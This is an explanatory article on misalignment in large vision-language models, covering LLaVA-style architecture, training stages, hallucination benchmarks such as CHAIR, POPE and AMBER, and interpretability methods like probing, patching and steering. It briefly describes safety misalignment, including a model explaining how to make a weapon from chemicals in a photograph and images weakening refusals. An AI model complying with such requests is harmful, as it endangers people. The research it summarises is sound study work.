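# Explaining misalignment in large vision-language models

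## What does misalignment mean in a vision-language model?

A large vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, to ask questions about charts and documents, or to get a description of a street they cannot see. Developers usually build one by joining an existing vision encoder, which turns an image into a list of vectors (strings of numbers), to an existing large language model, which continues a text one word or word-piece at a time. OpenAI's GPT-4V is a closed model. The LLaVA and Qwen-VL families are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and inspect the computation. Most of what researchers know about how vision-language models work internally comes from open-weight models of modest size.

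A vision-language model is misaligned when its answer contradicts the image, or when it complies with a harmful request that its safety training should have made it refuse. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained network, and they try to find where in the computation each failure begins.

### From pixels to an answer

A user might give LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a green apple on a table and ask, "What colour is the apple?" LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient example because its design is simple. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) lists the model's parts as a vision encoder called CLIP ViT-L/14, a small two-layer network as the connector, and the language model Vicuna 1.5 with 7 billion parameters.

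The encoder divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into patches of 14 by 14, which gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains that encoders of this kind flatten each patch, convert it into a vector with a learned matrix, and pass all the vectors through layers that mix information between patches. Each patch's vector therefore contains information about its surroundings as well as its own pixels. In LLaVA-1.5, each vector has 1,024 numbers. None of these numbers is labelled "apple" or "green", and any information the encoder has captured about the colour is spread over many numbers and probably over many patches.

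The language model cannot use these vectors directly, since its own word vectors have 4,096 numbers and a different layout. The connector, also called a projector or adapter, converts them. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the first LLaVA, whose connector was a single matrix $W$ that turned the encoder's features $Z_v$ into vectors $H_v = W Z_v$ of the same size as word vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers instead. Both connectors produce a sequence of visual tokens, which the language model processes alongside the words of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same step in Qwen2.5-VL, where the patch vectors enter the language model's context just as the vector of any other token would.

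From here on, the model handles image and word positions in the same way. The language model is a stack of transformer layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. Each position computes a query vector, which the model compares with a key vector at every earlier position. The better the match, the more of that earlier position's value vector is added. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both sublayers add their output to the vector already at that position, so changes accumulate from layer to layer. Because positions can't attend to later ones, and the image normally comes before the question, the question doesn't affect how the model processes the image positions. The colour has to reach the answer through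 later positions that attend back to the apple.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities $p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, v)$, where $t_i$ is the next word, $t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}$ are the earlier words, and $v$ stands for the visual tokens. "Green" should get the highest probability, but the score for "red" also reflects the language prior, which is the expectation the model learned from text alone, where apples are often red. The output step adds up the layers' contributions without a separate check against the picture, so "red" can still score highest even if the encoder captured the green correctly.

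Newer models vary how visual features reach the language model. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of patch features into one visual token and uses DeepStack, which injects features from several encoder layers into several layers of the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the name DeepStack covers quite different designs. In the original, the later injections add higher-resolution crops, with four times as many tokens as the main view for a square photograph. In Qwen3-VL, they keep the same grid and token count but come from different encoder depths. It's not clear how much DeepStack helps. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) says that it sped up training but brought no meaningful benchmark gain, so it was left out of that model. DeepStack still matters for locating failures,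 because visual evidence may enter a model that uses it at more than one depth.

Another family of models feeds the image in through cross-attention. The survey *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models as an example, and DeepMind's Flamingo is an earlier one. These models have extra attention layers in which the text positions supply the queries and the image features supply the keys and values. The image takes up no places in the word sequence, and its vectors do not pass through the language model's ordinary layers. Methods that track visual tokens through those layers, as much of the work on LLaVA does, therefore cannot be used here. BLIP-2, another early model, combines the two approaches. Its connector, the Q-Former, uses cross-attention to condense the patch vectors into a small, fixed number of vectors,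 which then enter the language model much as LLaVA's visual tokens do.

### How developers train the parts

Shu and colleagues divide training into three stages. The first trains the vision encoder, together with a text encoder, on a large collection of images with captions. The method is contrastive: it pulls the vectors of a matching image and caption together and pushes mismatched ones apart. For a batch of $N$ pairs, with $s_{ij}$ the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, the standard loss is

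$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling constant. CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA, adds the mirror-image term that picks the right image for each caption. The loss is small when each image lies much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch.

This stage may still matter even though the later ones now use so much data, but the evidence here is one team's comparison at one encoder size. STEP3-VL-10B compares a language-aligned encoder with DINOv3, which learns from images without captions, at 300 million parameters each. It concludes that language alignment in the encoder "remains a prerequisite" for efficient training.

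The second stage trains the connector, usually with the language model frozen so that it keeps its abilities in text. The third fine-tunes the parts jointly on questions and instructions about images. In the survey's account, the third stage updates every part, including the encoder, but practice varies. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) describes how the LLaVA team first trained only the projection matrix, on a subset of a caption dataset called CC3M, and then trained the projection and the language model together. (LLaVA papers call these stages one and two, since CLIP already existed.) The encoder stayed frozen in both, so if CLIP fails to capture some detail of the apple, LLaVA's training cannot add it to the encoder's output. The Qwen2.5-VL developers, by contrast, unfroze all three components for visual question answering, so the encoder could still adapt.

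As the survey and the LLaVA papers describe them, none of these stages is meant to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. When a model does refuse, it learned to do so from safety training of the language model, often on text alone, or from further safety training added later.

### Two meanings of alignment

This literature uses "alignment" in two senses. In the first, a model is aligned when its output agrees with the image. Failure to do so is cross-modal misalignment, which much of the literature calls hallucination. In the second, a model is aligned when it follows its safety training, and failure is safety misalignment. A model that correctly identifies the chemicals in a photograph and then explains how to make a weapon from them is aligned only in the first sense. One that mistakes a green apple for a grenade and declines to discuss it has misread the image but roughly followed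 its safety training. The two kinds of failure may share causes, since adding an image can weaken refusals that hold in text, but evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

Within the first sense, Shu and colleagues draw a further distinction. Representational alignment is the degree to which the internal vectors for an image and for its matching text lie close together in the model's shared vector space. Behavioural alignment is the model's ability to give accurate, factual and consistent text in response to an image. The simplest measure of the representational kind is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between an image vector $v$ and a text vector $t$:

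$$\cos(v,t) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

If $v = (3, 4)$ and $t = (4, 3)$, the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If $t = (4, -3)$, the similarity is 0. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. The survey treats scores near 1 as high alignment and scores near 0 as low. It also mentions subtler measures that compare neighbourhoods of vectors, for instance by checking whether the images nearest to a given image match the texts nearest to its caption.

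Shu and colleagues argue that representational misalignment sets the upper limit on a model's performance. If the vector for a picture of an apple lies nearer to "dog" than to "apple", the model may well treat the picture as one of a dog. This is plausible as a claim about the upper limit, but it doesn't tell us how many errors that limit causes. A model might encode the green of an apple clearly and still answer "red" because later layers failed to use that information. We can call this a utilisation failure, as distinct from a representation failure, in which the model doesn't encode the needed evidence at all. Both can produce the same wrong answer, so researchers need to examine the model's internals to tell them apart.

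### Object, attribute and relation errors

Shu and colleagues sort behavioural errors into three types, including attribute and relation errors. A model shown the green apple on a table makes an attribute error if it recognises the apple but calls it red, and a relation error if it says the apple is floating in the air. Relation errors can involve actions as well as positions, as in the survey's example of a model describing a man as "walking a car" when he is driving it.

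The survey's opening illustration of an object error is a model that fails to recognise an apple at all, but its formal definition covers only descriptions that include an object not in the image. Under that definition, adding an imaginary banana is an error, while overlooking the apple is not. The common captioning benchmarks mostly follow the formal definition, so "object error" will mean naming an object that is absent. Omissions also matter (a blind user may care a great deal about an unmentioned car), but they need a separate measure.

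### Counting invented objects in captions

The oldest standard measure, CHAIR, predates large vision-language models. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) proposed it to count invented objects in captions. The per-object score is the number of invented objects divided by the number of objects the caption mentions. The per-sentence score is the share of captions with at least one invented object. Lower is better for both. In the paper's example, a captioning model described a photograph of a woman talking on a phone as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is invented, so the per-object score is 0.33 and the per-sentence score is 1.

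CHAIR determines which objects are in an image using MSCOCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, and considers only its 80 object categories. A synonym list maps words such as "player" to "person". Rohrbach and colleagues count an object as present if it appears in either the image's object labels or its human-written captions, because each source misses things. The labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, and people rarely mention everything in a scene. Word matching can also cause errors. For example, the word "orange" in a caption about an orange cup can be counted as the fruit.

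CHAIR also depends heavily on caption length. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested the original LLaVA with two nearly equivalent instructions. The model invented objects in 32.7% of captions when asked to "generate a short caption" and in 62.7% when asked for "a brief description", while average caption length rose from 64 to 91 words. InstructBLIP, another early model, scored under 4% with both instructions, but its captions averaged about eight words. A low CHAIR score may therefore reflect accurate object recognition or only short captions.

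### Asking yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues responded with POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, which replaces captions with questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" They asked six questions about each of 500 MSCOCO images, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. Later work often uses an enlarged version. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes it as having three image datasets and 27,000 questions, including those for every way of choosing absent objects.

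The benchmark has three "splits", one for each way of choosing the absent objects. In the random split they come from anywhere in the dataset, so a question about the apple photograph might mention a snowboard. The popular split uses the most common objects in the dataset, such as a person or a chair. The adversarial split uses the objects that most often appear together with the ones in the picture, which for an apple on a table might be a banana, an orange or a knife. Li and colleagues included the last two splits because, in four of the models they tested, roughly half of the invented objects in captions belonged to the ten most common MSCOCO categories.

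Suppose the model is asked about an apple, a table and a bowl, which are in the photograph, and the adversarial questions ask about a banana, an orange and a knife, which are not. The model answers "yes" to everything except the orange. Accuracy is the share of all questions it gets right (four of six, or 67%). Precision is the share of its "yes" answers that are right (three of five, or 60%). Recall is the share of the present objects that it confirms (three of three, or 100%), but this perfect score means little because the model answers "yes" to nearly everything. Many papers combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is 75%.

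Real models have behaved this way. MultiModal-GPT, one of the early systems in the POPE study, answered "yes" almost every time and got 50% accuracy with an F1 of about 67%. The original LLaVA said "yes" to at least 95% of questions on every split. This bias also weakens one of the arguments for POPE. Li and colleagues showed that LLaVA's F1 barely changed across four wordings of the question (66.7 to 68.7), while its CHAIR score changed a lot. But a model that always says "yes" would score 66.7 under any wording, so the stability may come more from LLaVA's bias than from the benchmark. In their other check, which is more convincing, InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its own captions.

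LLaVA-1.5 is much better balanced. Shu and colleagues measured the 7-billion-parameter version on all three splits:

| POPE split | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.4% | 87.5% | 89.7% |
| Popular | 84.8% | 81.7% | 89.7% |
| Adversarial | 77.9% | 72.6% | 89.7% |

Recall stays fixed because the questions about present objects are the same each time, so the whole decline comes from absent objects. LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" for about 13% of them on the random split and about 34% on the adversarial one (calculated from the table). *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) describes the adversarial split as a test of reliance on language priors. That is a natural reading, but the score alone can't establish it. A model could mistake a blurry knife-shaped smudge next to an apple for a knife through either poor vision or expectation, and it would answer "yes" in both cases.

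### Beyond objects

POPE and CHAIR cover only objects. *H-POPE* (2024) extends the yes-or-no format to attributes. One especially hard setting uses attributes that appear in the image but belong to a different object. If a green apple sits on a brown table, the question might be whether the apple is brown. A model that detects brown in the image but doesn't link it to the table will fail.

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is broader still, with 1,004 images and 4,924 yes-or-no questions about existence, 7,628 about attributes and 1,664 about relations. It also scores free captions, using a CHAIR-style count and a measure of how many annotated objects the caption covers, which helps avoid rewarding captions that mention very little. The attribute questions cover state (colour or shape, for example), number and action. The relation questions cover only whether two objects are in direct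 contact. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) describes AMBER's relation category as covering spatial or semantic relationships, but AMBER does not test, for example, whether an apple is left of a bowl.

AMBER also reverses POPE's convention for precision and recall. It treats "no" as the answer to be detected, so recall is the share of false suggestions that the model rejects. In the six-question example above, recall is 100% under POPE's convention but 33% under AMBER's, because the model rejected only one of the three absent objects. Comparing recall between papers without checking the convention can therefore reverse the conclusion.

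Here are the results for LLaVA-1.5 and for GPT-4V, the best performer of the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2023:

| Model | Question type | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Existence | 71.5% | 100% | 71.5% | 83.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Attribute | 72.0% | 88.0% | 51.0% | 64.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Relation | 73.9% | 72.0% | 60.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4V | Existence | 89.6% | 100% | 89.6% | 94.5% |
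| GPT-4V | Attribute | 80.4% | 75.2% | 90.6% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4V | Relation | 84.0% | 77.1% | 90.3% | 83.2% |

Wang and colleagues concluded that existence errors were no longer a major problem for these models, while attributes were harder and relations hardest. The F1 scores also seem to show that existence is easiest, but they overstate performance on it. The correct answer to every existence question in AMBER is "no", so a "no" is never wrong and precision is 100% by construction. Recall is a fairer comparison. LLaVA-1.5's recall is lower on attributes and relations than on existence, and lowest on attributes. GPT-4V rejects about 90% of false suggestions of each type, but scores lower on attributes and relations because it also rejects true ones.

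## How do researchers look inside these models?

Researchers examine the vectors that a model computes on the way to its answer, for example to find out whether LLaVA-1.5 had encoded the green of an apple that it called red. Linear probes and the logit lens can show that information is present in a vector. Ablation, activation patching and steering can show that something inside the model affects the answer, because they change it and measure what happens. Attention maps and the features that sparse autoencoders find only describe the computation until researchers intervene on them. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes passive diagnostic tools from causal interventions. The distinction matters here because, in a utilisation failure, the information is present but has too little effect on the answer.

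### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. To test whether LLaVA-1.5 encodes the colour of an apple, a researcher could run the frozen model on many photographs of red and green apples and save the vector $h$ at a chosen layer and position each time. She would then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for green apples and negative for red ones, and test the probe on new photographs. If it does much better than chance, the vectors contain information that distinguishes the two colours and that a weighted sum can extract.

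Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, did this on a larger scale with LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5. For a given layer, they averaged the vectors over all image positions and trained a probe on the averages to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The probes did about as well as classifiers trained directly on the output of specialised vision networks, so the language model's layers contain information about the class of the main object. They note that this doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe found.

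A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. If most of the green apples in the training photographs were still on the tree, it might have learned to detect leaves. A failed probe doesn't show that the signal is absent, since the probe may have missed it, as Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) note in *Encoded but Unused*. Results also depend on the position being probed. The question can't affect the visual tokens that come before it, but the vector at the last position mixes image and question, so a probe there may detect what the question suggested. *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (2025) uses this mixing to find the layers at which the question's wording changes the representation. It trains probes at the last position with one question, then tests them at each layer with reworded questions.

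Probes can also trace less obvious properties. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) trained probes to recover each visual token's row and column in the image. In the vision encoders of LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5-8B (a newer open-weight model), position was easy to recover from the early layers but mostly lost by the final ones. Accuracy was low at the start of the language model, then rose to a peak around layer 12 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA and layer 7 in InternVL. Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that the language model rebuilds the grid from the order of the tokens, using the image's corners as anchors. This is a reasonable guess, but the probes only show where position is readable.

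Probing requires labelled examples and a separate classifier for each property, and a probe trained on "red" and "green" can't test for "purple". To avoid this, *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) proposes approximating the model's own language model as a linear classifier and letting a written prompt specify what to detect.

### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's output matrix, which normally acts only after the last layer, to a vector from an earlier layer. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $u_w$ is the row of the output matrix for the word $w$, then

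$$p_l(w \mid i) = \frac{\exp\left(u_w \cdot h_i^{(l)}\right)}{\sum_{w'} \exp\left(u_{w'} \cdot h_i^{(l)}\right)}$$

gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Some researchers, including Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, first put the vector through the model's final normalisation step, because the output matrix expects vectors of that scale.

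Applying this to a visual token shows which words its vector most resembles. A researcher can also choose one word, such as "apple", and compute its probability at every visual token. Laid out on the 24-by-24 grid, these probabilities form a rough heat map of where the model represents something apple-like. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, call these object confidence maps and report that they are often poor for Qwen2.5-VL.

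Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, that the lens can work on visual tokens. This was surprising because LLaVA isn't trained to predict words at image positions. They took 170 photographs containing a fairly large object and checked whether the top word at each of the object's positions was its name. In LLaVA-1.5, 23.7% of the positions matched on average. Choosing the best layer separately for each image raised this figure, but with a vocabulary of about 32,000 entries, chance would give a figure close to zero. The best layer was usually late, around 26 of 33. Some of the words were more specific than the object's name, such as "diam", presumably for the diamond pattern on a sweater.

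For Qwen2-VL-2B, the match was only 6.5%, but its vectors may hold the same information in a form that the output matrix doesn't translate into the object's name.

Neo and colleagues also found a case where the lens produced words that seemed to have no function. In a photograph of a bunch of apples, some background positions decoded to numbers, as if the model were counting the apples. When they removed those tokens, the model's description stayed the same, and the numbers still appeared in the lens. They suspect that the numbers were a by-product of the language model's processing.

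### Attention maps

In each attention head, position $i$ gives position $j$ a weight

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $q$ and $k$ are the query and key vectors and $d$ is their length. An attention map shows these weights, usually from the position that is about to produce the answer to each visual token, averaged over some heads and laid over the image. Other versions look inside the vision encoder. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, multiply the encoder's attention matrices across several layers to estimate which parts of the picture feed each visual token. They found that the resulting maps sometimes missed the relevant region.

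Attention weights measure how strongly one position draws on another. They don't show what the head copied or whether any later layer used it. A head could put most of its weight on the apple and copy the apple's shape but not its colour.

A related method, attention knockout, sets chosen attention weights to zero and measures how the answer changes. Neo and colleagues applied it to LLaVA-1.5 with about 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?" When they stopped the last position from attending to the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours in layers 15 to 24, the model kept 82% of its original performance. When they did so in every layer, it still kept 67%. Much of the information must therefore reach the last position indirectly, perhaps through the words of the question. Schaumlöffel and colleagues closed that route by blocking every position after the image from attending to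 the object. In LLaVA, this did the most damage in the early and middle layers, which would fit information about the object moving first to the question's words and later to the last position. In InternVL, it did the most damage in the middle and late layers.

### Changing the image and estimating the effect

The simplest intervention is input perturbation, which leaves the model's internals alone. A researcher hides, blurs or recolours part of the image and compares the model's answers. If covering the apple changes LLaVA's answer from "green", the apple's pixels affect the answer, but the researcher still doesn't know which layers carried the information. She also has to choose the replacement carefully, because a grey rectangle on a table is itself unusual. Schaumlöffel and colleagues used an inpainting model, which fills the gap with plausible background.

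Testing every patch this way is slow, so attribution methods estimate all the effects together from gradients. A gradient measures how much the answer's score would change if one input number changed very slightly. Because a single gradient can be misleading when the score has already levelled off, integrated gradients averages it along a path from a neutral input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

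Here $F$ is the score of interest, such as the logit (the score before softmax) of "Yes", and $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is the part of the change in $F$ credited to input $i$. Neo and colleagues approximated the integral with 50 steps.

Because these are estimates, researchers check them by removing the patches with the highest scores. Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) did this on Gemma 3-4B, Google's small open-weight model, in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*. Removing these patches lowered the probability of descriptive words in image captions. As a control, they paired photographs with questions that need no image, such as "What is 20 + 30?", and again removed the patches that their method ranked highest. The probability of the answer barely changed. If it had fallen, the drops for descriptive words might have come from damaging the image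 in general.

### Removing the object's tokens

Ablation removes or neutralises something inside the model. Neo and colleagues used it to find where LLaVA stores information about an object. The most obvious place is the visual tokens that cover the object. But the language model might instead rely on register tokens, a few background patches with unusually large vectors where vision encoders are known to store summaries of the whole image.

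The researchers chose photographs with one small object of the target type, covering about 2 to 4% of the image. Models sometimes guess an object from its surroundings, so the researchers kept only photographs where the model identified the object normally but failed when its pixels were masked with noise. They then replaced selected visual tokens with an average visual token, calculated from 50,000 other images. The average token contains no information about the image being tested but has a typical magnitude, so it disturbs the language model less than a row of zeros would. Finally, they asked the model to describe the image, answer a yes-or-no question about the object, or answer an open question whose answer was the object.

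For LLaVA-1.5, the shares of initially correct answers that became wrong were:

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Highest integrated gradients | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 250 | 24% | 0% | 17% |
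| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Out of 576 tokens, removing 33 on and around the object did far more damage than removing 250 random ones. It also did more damage than removing the 40 tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest. The tokens next to the object matter a lot, which makes sense because the encoder mixes information between patches before the language model receives them. The register tokens seem to matter very little for this task.

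The selection of photographs partly explains how large the effects are, but not why the damage is concentrated at the object's location, which was the question being studied. Neo and colleagues had excluded every case where the model could name the object from context, so 72% isn't an estimate of how often LLaVA depends on an object's own tokens in everyday photographs.

The LLaVA-1.5 evidence may also be weaker than it appears. The filtered dataset has 4,318 images, but every percentage in the description and yes-or-no columns matches a whole number of images out of 39 or 41, which suggests that those columns are based on only about 40 images. The yes-or-no results for LLaVA-Phi, the second model in the experiment, fit a sample of 488 and show the same pattern. Replacing the object and adjacent tokens reversed 86% of correct answers, while replacing the 40 highest-gradient tokens reversed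 27% and replacing 40 random tokens reversed none.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues repeated the test in May 2026 with 2,248 objects in 1,720 photographs. They used LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and InternVL3.5-8B, and asked each model to list the objects it could see. The next table gives the share of target objects that the models named, so lower numbers mean more damage:

| Model | Intact | Object tokens replaced | Highest-gradient tokens replaced | Random tokens replaced |
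|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 58% | 19% | 44% | 57% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 65% | 31% | 49% | 64% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83% | 33% | 71% | 83% |

The object covered about 8% of the tokens in LLaVA and 10 to 13% in InternVL. The comparison columns use 8% for LLaVA and 16% for InternVL. The pattern from 2024 therefore holds on a larger sample and on a model with a different encoder and language model.

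InternVL also shows how ablation can mislead. It receives each image twice, as a small overview and as a set of high-resolution tiles. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the object's tokens only in the tiles, accuracy fell by 6.6 points. It fell by 9.5 points when they replaced the tokens only in the overview, and by 50 when they replaced them in both. Testing only the tiles might have made them seem unimportant, because the overview compensated for the missing tokens.

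They also asked the models to draw a box around the object. The damage was even greater on this task, with InternVL's score falling from 73% to 11%. To see what determines the box, they copied some of the object's tokens into the surrounding area, and the predicted box grew to match. They then shuffled the tokens within the object. The two LLaVA models' scores fell by less than two points, but InternVL's fell from 73% to 38%. They concluded that the arrangement of the tokens is largely irrelevant, which is true of the LLaVA models, but it clearly matters for InternVL, the newer model.

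### Activation patching

Ablation shows that a component matters, but it can also break the model in ways unrelated to the question being studied. Activation patching usually works in the opposite direction, starting from a run without the image and testing which internal values, when restored, bring back the right answer.

Liu and colleagues use three runs. In the clean run, the model sees the image normally and the researcher saves its internal values. In the noised run, random noise on all the visual tokens pushes accuracy down to chance. The patched run repeats the noised run but restores one component $c$, such as the attention sublayer of one layer, to its clean value. The measure is the lead of the correct answer over the incorrect one, $\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{correct}) - \text{logit}(\text{incorrect})$. The indirect effect of the component and the total effect of the noise are

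$$\mathrm{IE}(c) = \Delta_{\text{patched}}(c) - \Delta_{\text{noised}}, \qquad \mathrm{TE} = \Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{noised}}$$

Suppose "green" leads "red" by 2 in the clean run. With the image noised, the lead is −1, so "red" is now ahead. Restoring one component raises the lead to 0.5. The component's indirect effect is 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5, and the total effect is 2 − (−1) = 3, so restoring it recovers half of the lead lost to the noise. The odds go from about 7 to 1 in favour of "green", to nearly 3 to 1 against, and back to about 1.6 to 1 in favour.

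Restoring the component is therefore enough to shift the answer by that much, for this image and this kind of noise. The model may not need the component, though, because another one may carry the same information. For the same reason, the indirect effects of all the components needn't add up to 3. A set of components that together produce a behaviour is called a circuit, and patching is a common way to look for one.

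What a patching experiment tests also depends on how the two runs differ. Noise removes all information about the image, so patching finds components that carry visual information of any kind. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) instead compares a photograph of a yellow banana with one of a blue banana, which isolates the colour. Across nine models, patching only the text positions at the chosen layer changed 0 to 2% of answers, while patching only the image positions reproduced most of the effect. *V-SEAM* (2025) edits a chosen object, attribute or relation in the image. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) keeps the image the same and changes the prompt, so that the model should answer from the picture in one run and from general knowledge in the other. It then patches in both directions.

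Schaumlöffel and colleagues compared photographs with versions in which they had erased the object, and patched one attention head at a time. Their score is much like IE divided by TE, but uses perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the right answer. In 50 photographs, nearly all heads scored close to zero. The few high-scoring heads were mostly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL, and the top ten for naming an object hardly overlapped with the top ten for locating it. Switching off the high-scoring heads hurt localisation much more than switching off the same number of low-scoring ones. Switching off the naming heads also hurt it badly, which suggests that the models identify an object before they locate it.

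Patching takes a lot of computation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which applies it to models that control robots, notes that every layer and position needs a separate run. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, with 32 layers, two sublayers in each and 576 visual tokens, that would be 36,864 runs for a single image. Many studies therefore patch whole layers or groups of positions at once.

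### Steering

Steering adds a direction to the model's vectors while it runs. A common way to find the direction is to average the vectors for two sets of images and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{green}} - \bar{h}_{\text{red}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. To remove a direction, the researcher subtracts the part of each vector that lies along it. If the model starts labelling red apples as green, and a random direction of the same size has no such effect, then the direction influences the model's colour descriptions. Showing that the model normally relies on this direction takes further evidence, since steering can push vectors well outside their usual range.

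Rajaram and colleagues steered LLaVA-NeXT between 50 random pairs of ImageNet classes by adding the vector at every image position. When they pushed a photograph of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting. Steering worked best in the early layers, probably because the model stops using the image positions about halfway through. Setting them all to zero after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of its descriptions.

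They also tried directions from the output matrix, which the logit lens uses to read words from visual tokens. These steered the model no better than random directions. The lens can therefore decode "apple" from a vector even if adding the output direction for "apple" wouldn't make the model respond as if the image contained one.

*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares layers of Gemma 3 by finding where steering each concept has the strongest effect. For entities, the effect was strongest at two separate depths, while for visual styles it was spread across the network. The pattern was similar in the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions.

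### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Probes and steering vectors can only find concepts that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts without labels. It is a small network that rewrites each internal vector $x$ as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{y} = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

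ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the last term penalises active features, so most features stay at zero for any given vector. Rajaram and colleagues' dictionary for LLaVA-NeXT has about 32,000 features, of which five on average are active at once. Damianos and colleagues explain that sparse autoencoders and transcoders differ in their target $y$. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, so $y = x$. A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP sublayer's output, so $y = \mathrm{MLP}(x)$, and its features describe what the sublayer does to the vector.

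A feature begins as an unlabelled number. Researchers usually name it by looking at the images that activate it most, but a feature that is active on apples might really respond to round things or to fruit bowls. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) instead label a feature by showing the model an empty image, turning up that feature in the vision encoder, and asking the model what it sees. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that changing features in CLIP steers LLaVA's output, so features in the encoder can affect the final text.

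Researchers can use transcoders to trace chains of features. Yang and colleagues were the first to do this in a vision-language model, Gemma 3-4B. They replaced every MLP with a transcoder and held the attention weights and other non-linear steps fixed at their values for one prompt, which makes the remaining computation linear. The input to each feature is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. These contributions form a graph from the image to the answer. In one case, the model miscounted the fingers on a six-fingered hand, and the graph suggested that features for an ordinary hand had strongly activated "five" and outweighed the evidence for "six".

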